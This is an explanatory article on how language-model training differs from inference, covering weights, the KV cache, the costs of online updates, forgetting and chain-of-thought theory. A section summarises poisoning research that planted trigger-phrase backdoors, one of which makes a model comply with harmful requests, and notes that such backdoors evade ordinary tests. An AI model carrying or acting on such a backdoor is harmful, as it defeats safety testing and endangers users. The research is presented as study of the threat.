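# Training-time learning and inference-time reasoning in language models

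## How a language model is trained and how it is run

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for each word that could come next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models, which are neural networks whose behavior depends on billions of stored numbers. Such a model can get better at a task in two ways. In training-time learning, its developers train it further, which changes the stored numbers. In inference-time reasoning, the model does more computation on the question with the numbers it already has, for instance by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Inference means running a trained model to produce output.

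Training-time learning and inference-time reasoning both give users better answers, and users usually cannot tell which process produced them. Distinguishing the two processes requires knowing what a model consists of, which parts change during training, and which change when it runs.

### Tokens, weights and the forward pass

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an index number. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Vocabularies include parts of words because single letters would make every text very long, while a vocabulary of only whole words would be huge and still could not represent words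 missing from it.

The stored numbers are the model's parameters, commonly called weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to a probability for each possible next token. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, wrote out the whole procedure as pseudocode for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. It goes roughly like this. The network looks up a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, for each token in the input, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it. The layer multiplies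 each token's vector by three matrices of weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token t up to and including the current one, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The attention step outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share αₜ, so tokens whose keys match the query contribute most. A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, another weight matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are then converted into probabilities. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the".

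The queries, keys, values, shares and layer outputs are activations, which are temporary numbers that the network computes from the weights and the input. Changing the input changes the activations but not the weights.

### The sampling loop and the key-value cache

Each forward pass yields one token, so the software runs a loop to write a paragraph. It computes the probabilities for the next token, draws a token from them, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In the example, after the software appends "all" to the phrase, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The loop ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often.

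A model's context is everything it takes as input when it produces the next token. Developers usually put a system prompt before the user's question, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude models is thousands of tokens long, according to Jurafsky and Martin. The context also includes earlier turns of the conversation and whatever the model has written so far in its current answer. A token that the model wrote influences the next one in the same way as a token that the user typed.

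Run naively, the loop would waste a great deal of work, because each pass would recompute the keys and values of every earlier token. They cannot have changed, since each position draws only on itself and the positions before it, and new text arrives at the end. So the software keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache (KV cache). *PrefillShare* (2026) writes the forward pass in a form that makes the bookkeeping plain. In slightly simplified notation:

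(y, ΔC) = F(x, C; θ)

The network F takes the current input x, the existing cache C and the weights θ. It returns the next token y and an addition ΔC to the cache. Each token therefore makes C larger but leaves θ unchanged.

Engineers split the process into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, fills the cache and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one by one, and at each step the hardware must read the weights and the cache from memory again, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains.

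The cache is temporary but large. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives its size in bytes as 2 × L × H × D × S × b, for L layers, H sets of keys and values per layer, vectors of length D, S tokens and b bytes per number. The factor of 2 is there because keys and values are stored separately. A model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers, 8 sets per layer and vectors of length 128, at two bytes per number, needs about 320 kilobytes of cache per token, or about 40 gigabytes for a single request of 128,000 tokens. Its weights take up about 140 gigabytes at the same precision. A hundred simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each would need about a terabyte of cache, several times the size of the weights, which all the requests share.

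Serving systems once deleted the cache as soon as a request finished, but many now keep parts of it. If a thousand requests begin with the same system prompt, the software can compute the keys and values for that prompt once and reuse them for every request. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) calls this technique prefix caching. How long a cache is kept and who can share it are commercial choices. Lockwood reports in *kv cache*, a page of technical notes, that Anthropic sells cache storage for 5 or 60 minutes, and that in 2026 it narrowed the sharing of cached text from a customer's whole organization to a single workspace.

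When the opening of a request is already in the cache, the answer comes sooner and costs less. Caching does not make the model any better at its task, because the cached numbers are the same ones the network would have computed from that text.

### One training step

Training begins with the same forward pass and adds three operations. If the training text contains "So long and thanks for all", the right answer at each position is the next word in the text, so nobody has to label it.

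1. Prediction. The model computes a probability distribution for the next token at every position in the text. Because the whole text is available in advance, it can do so for all positions in one pass, where generation has to go token by token.
2. Loss. The software takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adds up the negative logarithms. A probability of 0.44 for "all" costs 0.82; a probability of 1 would cost nothing.
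3. Backward pass. Starting from the loss, the software works back through the layers and computes, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The full set of these rates is the gradient.
4. Update. An optimizer moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version the rule is θ ← θ − η∇loss(θ), where ∇loss is the gradient and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

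Steps 3 and 4 together make up a gradient step. Developers mostly use more refined update rules than this one, but those rules still act on the weights. The usual choice when Phuong and Hutter wrote was Adam, which adapts the step for each weight to the recent history of its gradients. In their pseudocode, the training routine takes data and weights and returns new weights. The inference routine takes trained weights and a prompt and generates text without changing the weights.

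A commercial model is trained over a very large number of gradient steps, in phases that differ mainly in the source of the training signal. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in enormous collections of text, largely from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, it predicts the tokens of good responses to instructions. This teaches it to carry out a request, whereas a purely pretrained model might just continue the text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Jurafsky and Martin count four stages because they separate training on preferences between pairs of answers from training on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

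### A model with one weight

The difference between changing the weights and changing the context is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Take logistic regression, a classifier that Stanford's *Logistic Regression*, a set of lecture slides, presents as the foundation of neural networks. With a single weight w and a single input x, it computes

p = sigmoid(w·x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

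Let p be the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and let x represent the context. At the start, w = 0.5 and x = 1, so p = 0.622.

We now train the model for one step. The target is 1 because the token is correct, and the loss is −ln p = 0.474. The gradient of this loss is (p − 1)·x = −0.378. With a learning rate of 1, the update gives w = 0.5 + 0.378 = 0.878. On the same input, the model now computes p = 0.706, and the loss falls to 0.348.

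If we keep the untrained model's w but change the context so that x = 2, as if someone had added a helpful hint to the prompt, then w·x = 1 and p = 0.731. Judged by this one answer, the untrained model with the hint beats the trained model without it, but the trained model does better when neither has the hint.

| Situation | w | x | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1 | 0.622 |
| After one gradient step | 0.878 | 1 | 0.706 |
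| No training, context changed | 0.5 | 2 | 0.731 |
| No training, context back to the original | 0.5 | 1 | 0.622 |
| Trained model, any later use with the original context | 0.878 | 1 | 0.706 |
| Trained model, context changed as well | 0.878 | 2 | 0.853 |

Training and a better context can both raise p, as in the last row, and in practice developers use them together.

Two other features of the toy model carry over to large ones. First, what a context can do depends on what training has already put in the weights. The hint worked only because w was positive. With a negative weight, moving x from 1 to 2 would have lowered p. Second, a gradient step changes the output for nearly every input, whereas a change to the context does not affect other contexts. The step above used a single example with x = 1, but it also lowered p at x = −1 from 0.378 to 0.294.

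A real model has billions of weights and no single dial for its context. Unlike the toy model, it also generates part of that context.

### Four questions to ask of any process

The example suggests four questions that apply to any method of improving a model's answers.

1. Which numbers change? The gradient step changed w. The hint changed x, and with it the activation w·x and the output p.
2. What signal drives the change? The gradient step needed a target and a loss. The hint needed neither: someone supplied it, and the model computed its output in the ordinary way.
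3. How long does the change last? The new w stays until somebody trains the model again or restores an old copy. The effect of the hint lasts as long as the hint is in the context.
4. Which users share it? Everyone whose request runs on the updated weights gets the effect of the gradient step. The hint helps only the conversation that contains it.

A plain chat with a large model is clearly inference. The prompt changes the context and the activations, and Jurafsky and Martin write that whatever the model picked up from it "has vanished" when the conversation ends.

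Many chatbots appear to remember their users from one conversation to the next, but this does not show that the model has been trained on those conversations. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article, explains that in Claude's case the product stores information from chats in a separate database, which the model can consult as it would a web page or an attached file. The stored text may last for months, but it belongs to one user and has an effect only when it enters the context. The weights are the same for a user with a long history as for a new user. With prefix caching, many requests share the cached numbers, but no one's answers improve. Something can therefore persist, or be shared by many users, without the model having been trained, so each of the four questions needs its own answer.

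## Why the weights stay fixed while a model is in use

A chatbot's weights stay the same during a conversation because the serving software reads them in the forward pass but has no step that changes them. To change them, developers would have to add the parts of a training step that serving leaves out: a target or reward, a backward pass and an optimizer.

A server could update the model's weights with a gradient step after every conversation, or even after every message, and researchers have built systems that do something similar. Keeping the weights fixed is therefore a design choice, made partly because of cost and partly because of what the updates would do to the model.

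The usual software is designed for fixed weights. According to *Framing LLM Inference*, a chapter of an online book, a server loads the weights into the memory of its GPUs (the chips that run the network) when it starts and keeps them there while it runs. Loading 140 gigabytes from a fast solid-state drive takes about 20 seconds, far too long to repeat for each request.

### What an update costs

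Serving a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB of memory at two bytes (16 bits) per weight, plus room for the key-value caches. Training needs several more numbers for every weight. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts them for a common setup, mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer. In mixed precision, the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, while the optimizer uses 32-bit numbers because small updates would otherwise be lost to rounding. Adam also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

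| Contents of memory | Bytes per weight | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average squared gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total for training | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Serving needs only the weights, listed in the first row, which take up an eighth of the total. On chips with 96 GB of memory each, such as Google's TPU v5p, the weights fit on two chips, while the full training state needs twelve.

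*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the count of 16 bytes as its standard, but other conventions give different totals. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, arrives at 700 GB for a model of this size because it leaves out the gradients and the 32-bit copy. Training would take less memory with a simpler optimizer, or if the developer updated only some of the weights. Serving can take less memory too. *How To Scale Your Model* gives 70 GB for the same model when a developer rounds each weight to 8 bits before serving it.

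These figures exclude activations. During serving, the software can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but training has to store or recompute them for the backward pass. How To Scale Your Model estimates that storing them takes 20.9 terabytes for a training batch of 4 million tokens, with four saved sets of activations per layer. That is about 5 megabytes per token, so a chat of 1,000 tokens would need only about 5 gigabytes. A server that learned from single chats would need far more memory for the weights, gradients and optimizer numbers, which take up a terabyte.

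Training increases the number of arithmetic operations less steeply than it increases memory use. A forward pass uses each of the N weights in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2N operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many. *CWM* (2025) explains that the software has to compute gradients with respect to a layer's weights, for the optimizer, and with respect to the layer's inputs, to continue to the layer before. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, an estimate that goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For 70 billion weights, that is 420 billion operations per token, compared with 140 billion for a forward pass alone.

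The rule leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with all earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* calculates that in a network as wide as this one, these comparisons take as much computation as everything else only at around 64,000 tokens. The rule also assumes that every token uses every weight. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N is the number of weights that the token uses.

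A gradient step on a short chat would thus take about three times as many operations as one forward pass over the same text. For 1,000 tokens, that is about a second of work for a single TPU v5p at its theoretical top speed. A company could spare this computation for some purposes, but it would find it harder to give up serving many people at once with one set of weights.

### One copy for many users

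When a server generates tokens for a single request, reading the weights from memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore process many requests in a batch. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, a 2023 paper on serving software, explains that batched requests use the same weights, so they can share the time spent moving them.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this saving in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*. They ran a model with 7 billion weights on an Nvidia H100, a GPU common in data centers, using batches of different sizes. With prompts of 512 tokens, one generation step took 2.66 joules for a single request and 9.15 joules for 256 requests. Energy per request therefore fell to about 0.036 joules, a reduction by a factor of more than 70. The energy saving is smaller when requests are long,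 because each one adds its own cache and computation. Large batches also matter for speed. *All About Transformer Inference*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that a TPU v5e, a Google chip for serving models, must generate tokens for about 240 requests at once before arithmetic rather than memory becomes the limit.

If the model learned from each user by updating a personal copy of the weights, 240 users of the 70-billion-weight model would need 33.6 terabytes for weights alone. The hardware would have to read each copy separately, which would remove the benefit of batching. If all users shared one copy instead, every update from one person's chat would alter the answers that everyone else gets. It would also interfere with conversations in progress, because their cached keys and values came from the old weights. The server would have to recompute those caches or continue with a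 mixture of old and new entries. Personal updates require fewer resources with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while the main ones stay fixed.

### New training can damage old skills

Updating the weights can also make the model worse, because many different tasks use the same weights. A step that helps with one input can harm the output for others, as the gradient step in the one-weight model did at x = −1. When a network loses earlier abilities in this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

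In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested a situation close to learning from chats. They taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, using paraphrases of a single fact in each training batch. The model's score on Natural Questions, a question set not used in this training, fell by 89% when they updated all the weights and by 71% when they used LoRA, a common kind of adapter.

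Their own method did much better. They built a model with a table of a million memory slots, and for each fact they updated only the 500 or so slots that the fact used heavily and ordinary text used little. The model learned at least as many of the new facts, and its score on Natural Questions fell by 11%. How much a model forgets therefore depends partly on how developers update it.

Lin and colleagues chose the single-fact setup because it is hard. A pretraining batch of 4 million tokens mixes text from many sources, so the gradients of unrelated passages partly balance each other. One user's message is short and concerns one subject, and Lin and colleagues expect repeated updates on such data to be especially damaging. In a second experiment, they trained on more varied text, made by rewriting Wikipedia passages in many ways. With conventional training, the model then learned much more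 of the new material, though it still forgot more than with the sparse method.

Other groups' results differ in degree. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, used the sparse method to train a model with half a billion weights for a medical exam. The exam score rose by 2.5 percentage points, while scores on two tests of older abilities stayed within about a point of their earlier values. Full training and LoRA raised the exam score by more but clearly weakened the older abilities.

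Some of the loss of ability may also be temporary. In *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), Cognizant reports on its own research into training with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves toward those that score well. Accuracy on a test of common sense fell by 8 points over the first 300 iterations and then returned to its original level. A provider that updated a live model would still have to serve the less accurate model until it recovered.

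All these experiments used small models, with at most 7 billion weights where the size is known, so we cannot tell from them how quickly a commercial model would deteriorate. Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems need to keep learning after release. Still, the evidence supports caution about updating a shared model after every chat. In a separate training run, developers can mix old data with the new, test the resulting model and discard it if it is worse, but live updates would leave little time for these steps.

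### Chats carry no reliable reward

A gradient step also needs a training signal. Suppose a chatbot correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." The server could turn this exchange into a training signal in several ways, all of them poor. Training the model to predict the user's words would teach it to write like a mistaken user. Training it on its own answer would make that answer more likely whether or not it was right. Treating the complaint as a low reward would make the correct answer less likely.

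Many users correct real mistakes, but separating good corrections from bad ones requires some independent check, and most conversations offer none. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot judge whether a letter of condolence was any good. Thanks and complaints mostly show whether the user was pleased. Transformer notes that praise in a chat currently has no effect on a model's weights, and that if it did, hostile users could easily train the model to be racist.

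### Poisoning and privacy

An attacker might not need to contribute much text to corrupt a model in this way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each made up of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared but behave normally otherwise.

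The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned a finished chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

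Souly and colleagues did not test a service that learns from live chats, and their models were far smaller than today's leading ones. Providers could also filter their training data. Still, one person could easily produce 250 chats, and if the number of malicious examples matters rather than their proportion, a service could not rely on its millions of honest users to dilute them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors in the study.

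Updating the weights from chats would create a privacy problem even without an attacker, because the model might later repeat one user's private details to another. A provider can delete a stored conversation, but a gradient step spreads the conversation's effect over weights that all users share, with no record of which part of the change came from whom. To be certain of removing that effect, the provider would have to return to a copy of the weights from before the update and redo all later training without the conversation.

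### A safety test applies to one set of weights

Before releasing a model, developers test what it can do and how it responds to dangerous requests. If the weights then changed with every conversation, the test results would no longer describe the model in use. The experiment by Lin and colleagues with 1,000 facts shows how far a model can drift in a short time. Developers would have to repeat the tests continually, or show that their updates cannot affect the behavior they tested for.

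Fixed weights also make ordinary maintenance possible. When a customer reports a fault, engineers can run the same version on the same input, and if a new version performs badly, they can restore the old one. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, said in an interview on the company's website. He warned that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. IBM has a commercial interest in this view because it sells AI models to businesses, which value predictability, but the practical point holds for any provider.

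Tests can miss problems even when the weights stay fixed. A model with a backdoor like those Souly and colleagues planted can pass ordinary tests, because the backdoor changes its behavior only when the trigger appears. A model can also behave in untested ways, with the same weights, if someone gives it a new system prompt or connects it to new tools.

### What survives when a user corrects a chatbot

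Suppose a chatbot recommends a train line, and the user replies that the line closed last year. For the rest of the conversation the chatbot suggests buses, because the correction is in its context. If the user then asks the same question in a new chat, the chatbot's answer depends on the product around the model.

Without a memory feature, the chatbot may well recommend the train again. The provider may have kept a transcript of the first conversation, but the model does not receive it. A memory feature helps only if the software saved a note about the closure and retrieves it for this question, so deleting the note removes the effect.

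The provider may also collect chats and use them to train a later model. This training runs separately from the live service, on data the provider has selected, and produces a new version. The correction about the train line might not be in that data, or might have too little influence to matter among millions of other texts. If it does have an effect, the effect is the same for everyone who uses the new version. Whether the provider may use the chats depends on its terms and the user's account settings. This is separate from whether the memory feature is on, since a company can store notes without training on them and can train on chats without offering memory.

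| | What changes | What drives the change | How long it lasts | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction within a chat | Context and activations | The user's message; no loss or reward | While the message is in the context | That conversation |
| Product memory | A stored note, and later the context | The software saves and retrieves the note | Until someone deletes the note | Usually one user |
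| Later training on chats | The weights of a new version | A loss or reward chosen by the developer | As long as that version is in use | All users of that version |

### Why fixed weights can still give different answers

A model can answer the same question differently a day later without having learned anything, though users sometimes take the difference as evidence of learning. The software usually samples tokens at random, so two runs can diverge at any word. The context may also differ because the provider has edited the system prompt or a memory feature has added a note.

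Answers can vary even when the context is identical and the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. On a GPU, the order of additions can depend on how many other requests are in the batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and everything after that token may then change. Because the length of an answer could therefore depend on the server's other requests, Luo and colleagues fixed every answer at its length in the original run when they measured energy use.

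A provider can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The weights are then different, though no conversation changed them. Anyone can check an open model for such a change by comparing its weight files from two dates, but users of a hosted service have to rely on the version names the provider publishes.

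## What chain-of-thought and multistage inference do

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. These steps become part of the context, so they can improve the answer without changing the weights. In multistage inference, software splits the work into several calls to the model, such as a draft, a critique and a revision, and passes the text from each call to the next.

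### Multiplying 47 by 36

Suppose a user asks for 47 × 36 and the model must reply with only the number. It then has to compute 1692 in a single forward pass. If the model is allowed to write out steps, it can divide the work among several passes. The table treats each number as one token, although many models split longer numbers into pieces.

| End of the context | Next number | Work left for this pass |
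|---|---|---|
| 47 × 30 = | 1410 | One multiplication |
| 47 × 6 = | 282 | One smaller multiplication |
| 1410 + 282 = | 1692 | One addition |

The model also writes the text between these numbers, such as "47 × 6 =", using one pass per token. Those tokens help by breaking the problem into parts that a single pass can handle.

At the last step, the key-value cache already holds entries for the products 1410 and 282. Attention can draw on both, so the layers only have to add them.

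Suppose someone changes 282 to 292 just before the model writes the final number. The software recomputes the cache from that token onward, and the model continues from the altered text. If the model adds the written numbers, it gets 1702. It might still write 1692, because the question remains in the context and a large model may be able to multiply 47 by 36 without writing out the steps. It might also point out that 292 looks wrong. The outcome shows how much the answer depends on the written step.

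The intermediate steps, 47 × 30 = 1410 and 47 × 6 = 282, change only the context and activations of one conversation, and only while they remain in that context. They involve no loss or reward. When the next user asks for 47 × 36, the model starts without those results, and it is no better at 47 × 37 than it was before.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Google researchers Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Show Your Work*, where they called the intermediate text a scratchpad. In one experiment, they asked models to evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. With a scratchpad, the model wrote the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total, 5. The polynomials had whole-number coefficients and a degree of at most three, and the test set contained 2,000 of them.

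The researchers ran the experiment in two ways. They gave a model with 137 billion weights four worked examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. They also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 polynomials.

| | 137 billion weights, examples in the prompt | 8 billion weights, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 8.8% correct | 31.8% correct |
| Scratchpad | 20.1% correct | 50.7% correct |

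Written reasoning steps helped both with and without training. The two columns come from models of different sizes, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of training alone.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to problems in ordinary language. They put eight questions with worked solutions into the prompt, and the model imitated the format. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models with far fewer than 100 billion weights did not benefit and wrote fluent but illogical steps.

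When the model gave its answer before its reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all. The sampling loop would lead us to expect this, because the pass that produces the answer cannot use text that comes later. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) found that invalid reasoning in the worked examples did only slight harm, while irrelevant or incoherent steps did much more. This suggests that the examples mainly showed the model what kind of text to write, and that the arithmetic was already in its weights.

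Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought without being asked, have since replaced worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that long reasoning is now both a goal of training and a product feature. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for instance, have a thinking mode and a setting that limits how long they reason. Training teaches these models to reason at length, but their weights stay fixed while they answer a user's question, as in older models.

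### Why each written token adds serial work

Some computations need many steps, each using the result of the one before. Each layer of a network works on the output of the layer below, so a network with L layers can do only a limited number of these steps in one pass. A longer prompt adds positions for the network to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, and the next pass can build on it. A chain of T tokens therefore allows a computation up to about T × L layers deep.

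*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit in small transformers. Its hardest task amounts to following an object through a list of rotations and naming which of 60 orientations it ends in. Without a chain of thought, models lost track after about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, however long the list was. Four-layer models trained to write down the orientation after every rotation solved every length tested, up to 128 rotations. Models that wrote it down less often did no better than guessing.

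The models still needed their chains after further training. After reinforcement learning on lists of 32 rotations, with a reward only for the final answer, they were right 71% to 80% of the time with their chains. With meaningless text in place of the chains, accuracy fell below 2%, about the level of chance.

### What the theorems prove

The theory describes computations as circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which limits how many operations can follow one another. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may contain majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

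Earlier work had shown that transformers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how this limit changes when a transformer can write steps before it answers.

| Number of steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with an amount of memory proportional to log n |
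| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can recognize, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. A finite automaton with 60 states can track an object through rotations.

The central result compares transformers with a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. For t steps,

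TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

The left side means that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t intermediate tokens. The right side limits a transformer with t steps to what a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to t + log n.

These results assume that the number of bits in each activation can grow with the logarithm of the text length. The positive results also require an idealized form of attention that divides its weight equally among the tokens it selects, a rule that stops a position from attending to itself, and a slightly modified normalization step. The claim that a linear number of steps adds power depends on TC⁰ being smaller than a related class called NC¹, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

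Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed that each number has a constant number of bits and that the computer rounds after every operation, as real hardware does. Without chain-of-thought steps, such a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates, so it cannot tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Allowing about log n steps does not help, because a shallow circuit can try every possible chain of that length at once. Ten binary steps, for instance, have only 1,024 possible outcomes.

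However, the transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can if it has T steps and vectors whose length grows with log n. The proof assigns one gate to each step. The position encoding specifies which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches the two input values, the small network at that position computes the gate's output, and the model outputs the result as the next token.

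Li and colleagues' proof allows different weights for each input length, and neither paper shows that training would find the weights it describes. The theorems also do not prove that a model needs intermediate steps to multiply 47 by 36. Multiplication is in TC⁰, even for very long numbers, so a shallow circuit can do it, but a trained model may not have learned such a circuit. This happened in experiments by He and colleagues, where models without a chain of thought reached only 25% on the longest inputs of an easier, rotation-like task that a shallow circuit can solve perfectly.

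Li and colleagues trained transformers to combine a series of permutations of five items. One group of models learned to write each partial result before the answer. Another group received the same partial results as training targets but had to answer without writing them first. The models that wrote the steps could solve the task, while the second group's accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing one item out of five. Training on the partial results did not make up for losing the extra forward passes that models run when they write the steps.

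### Dots and hidden vectors

Written steps give the model more computation and put useful text in its context. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by replacing the steps with filler, such as a row of dots. When Wei and colleagues had their models write dots before the answer, accuracy was about the same as when the models answered directly.

Small transformers can learn to use dots, though. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a model with 34 million weights to tell whether any three items in a list add up to zero, adding digit by digit without carrying. It reached 100% accuracy with dots and failed without them. The model could use each dot's position to add one pair of items, then check all the sums against the remaining items at once. It learned to use the dots only after training on written solutions that split the problem into independent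 parts.

Filler tokens such as dots give the network more room to compute in parallel. Their text is the same whatever the network has computed, so they do not carry a result back to the first layer. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens cannot solve anything outside TC⁰.

Larger models can use filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave the open model DeepSeek V3 problems such as "if a is 51 and b is 2a − 21, what is 3b − 79?" Filler between the question and the answer raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%, and that of another open model, Kimi K2, from 18% to 36%. Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model processes that filler before it reaches the question.

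The activations at the positions of the dots contained intermediate values such as b. When the cache entries for 100 dots were copied from one simple addition problem into another, the model gave the first problem's answer in 13% of cases. The cache entries therefore carried information that the text of the dots did not. With the dots, the values appeared layer by layer, much as in an ordinary single pass. When the model wrote out its steps instead, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it.

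These gains fit the theory because the problems are short enough for one pass to do the serial part. The long rotation problems require more serial work than one pass can do, which explains why He and colleagues' models stayed at chance even with filler.

Unlike filler, latent reasoning feeds results back into the model, and it does so without writing any text. The model uses its latest internal vector as the next input instead of choosing a token, and returns to text only for the answer (*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, 2026). Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a model to work this way with a method called Coconut (*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, 2024). It did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require search, and the researchers found that one vector could represent several possible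 next steps at once. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, far less than a vector of a thousand or more numbers can carry.

Having more information in each step does not guarantee better answers. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 3 billion weights solved GSM8K problems on a single attempt 58.9% of the time with written steps, 57.2% with a latent method called CODI and 28.4% with Coconut. Nye and colleagues had suggested that text might help because choosing a token forces the model to settle on a definite value, so small errors are less likely to build up from step to step. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) altered single latent steps in Coconut and CODI and found that the steps behave more like stages with separate functions than like identical extra layers.

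Latent reasoning shows that a model can compute serially without producing readable text. A latent reasoning loop that runs at inference without changing the weights belongs with chain-of-thought rather than with training, although developers usually have to train a model to use it.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

The filler experiments support the objection that the reasoning that produces the answer may happen in the activations, and that the written steps may be only a plausible story. Whether the answer depends on the text is a separate question from whether the text discloses what led the model to the answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer.

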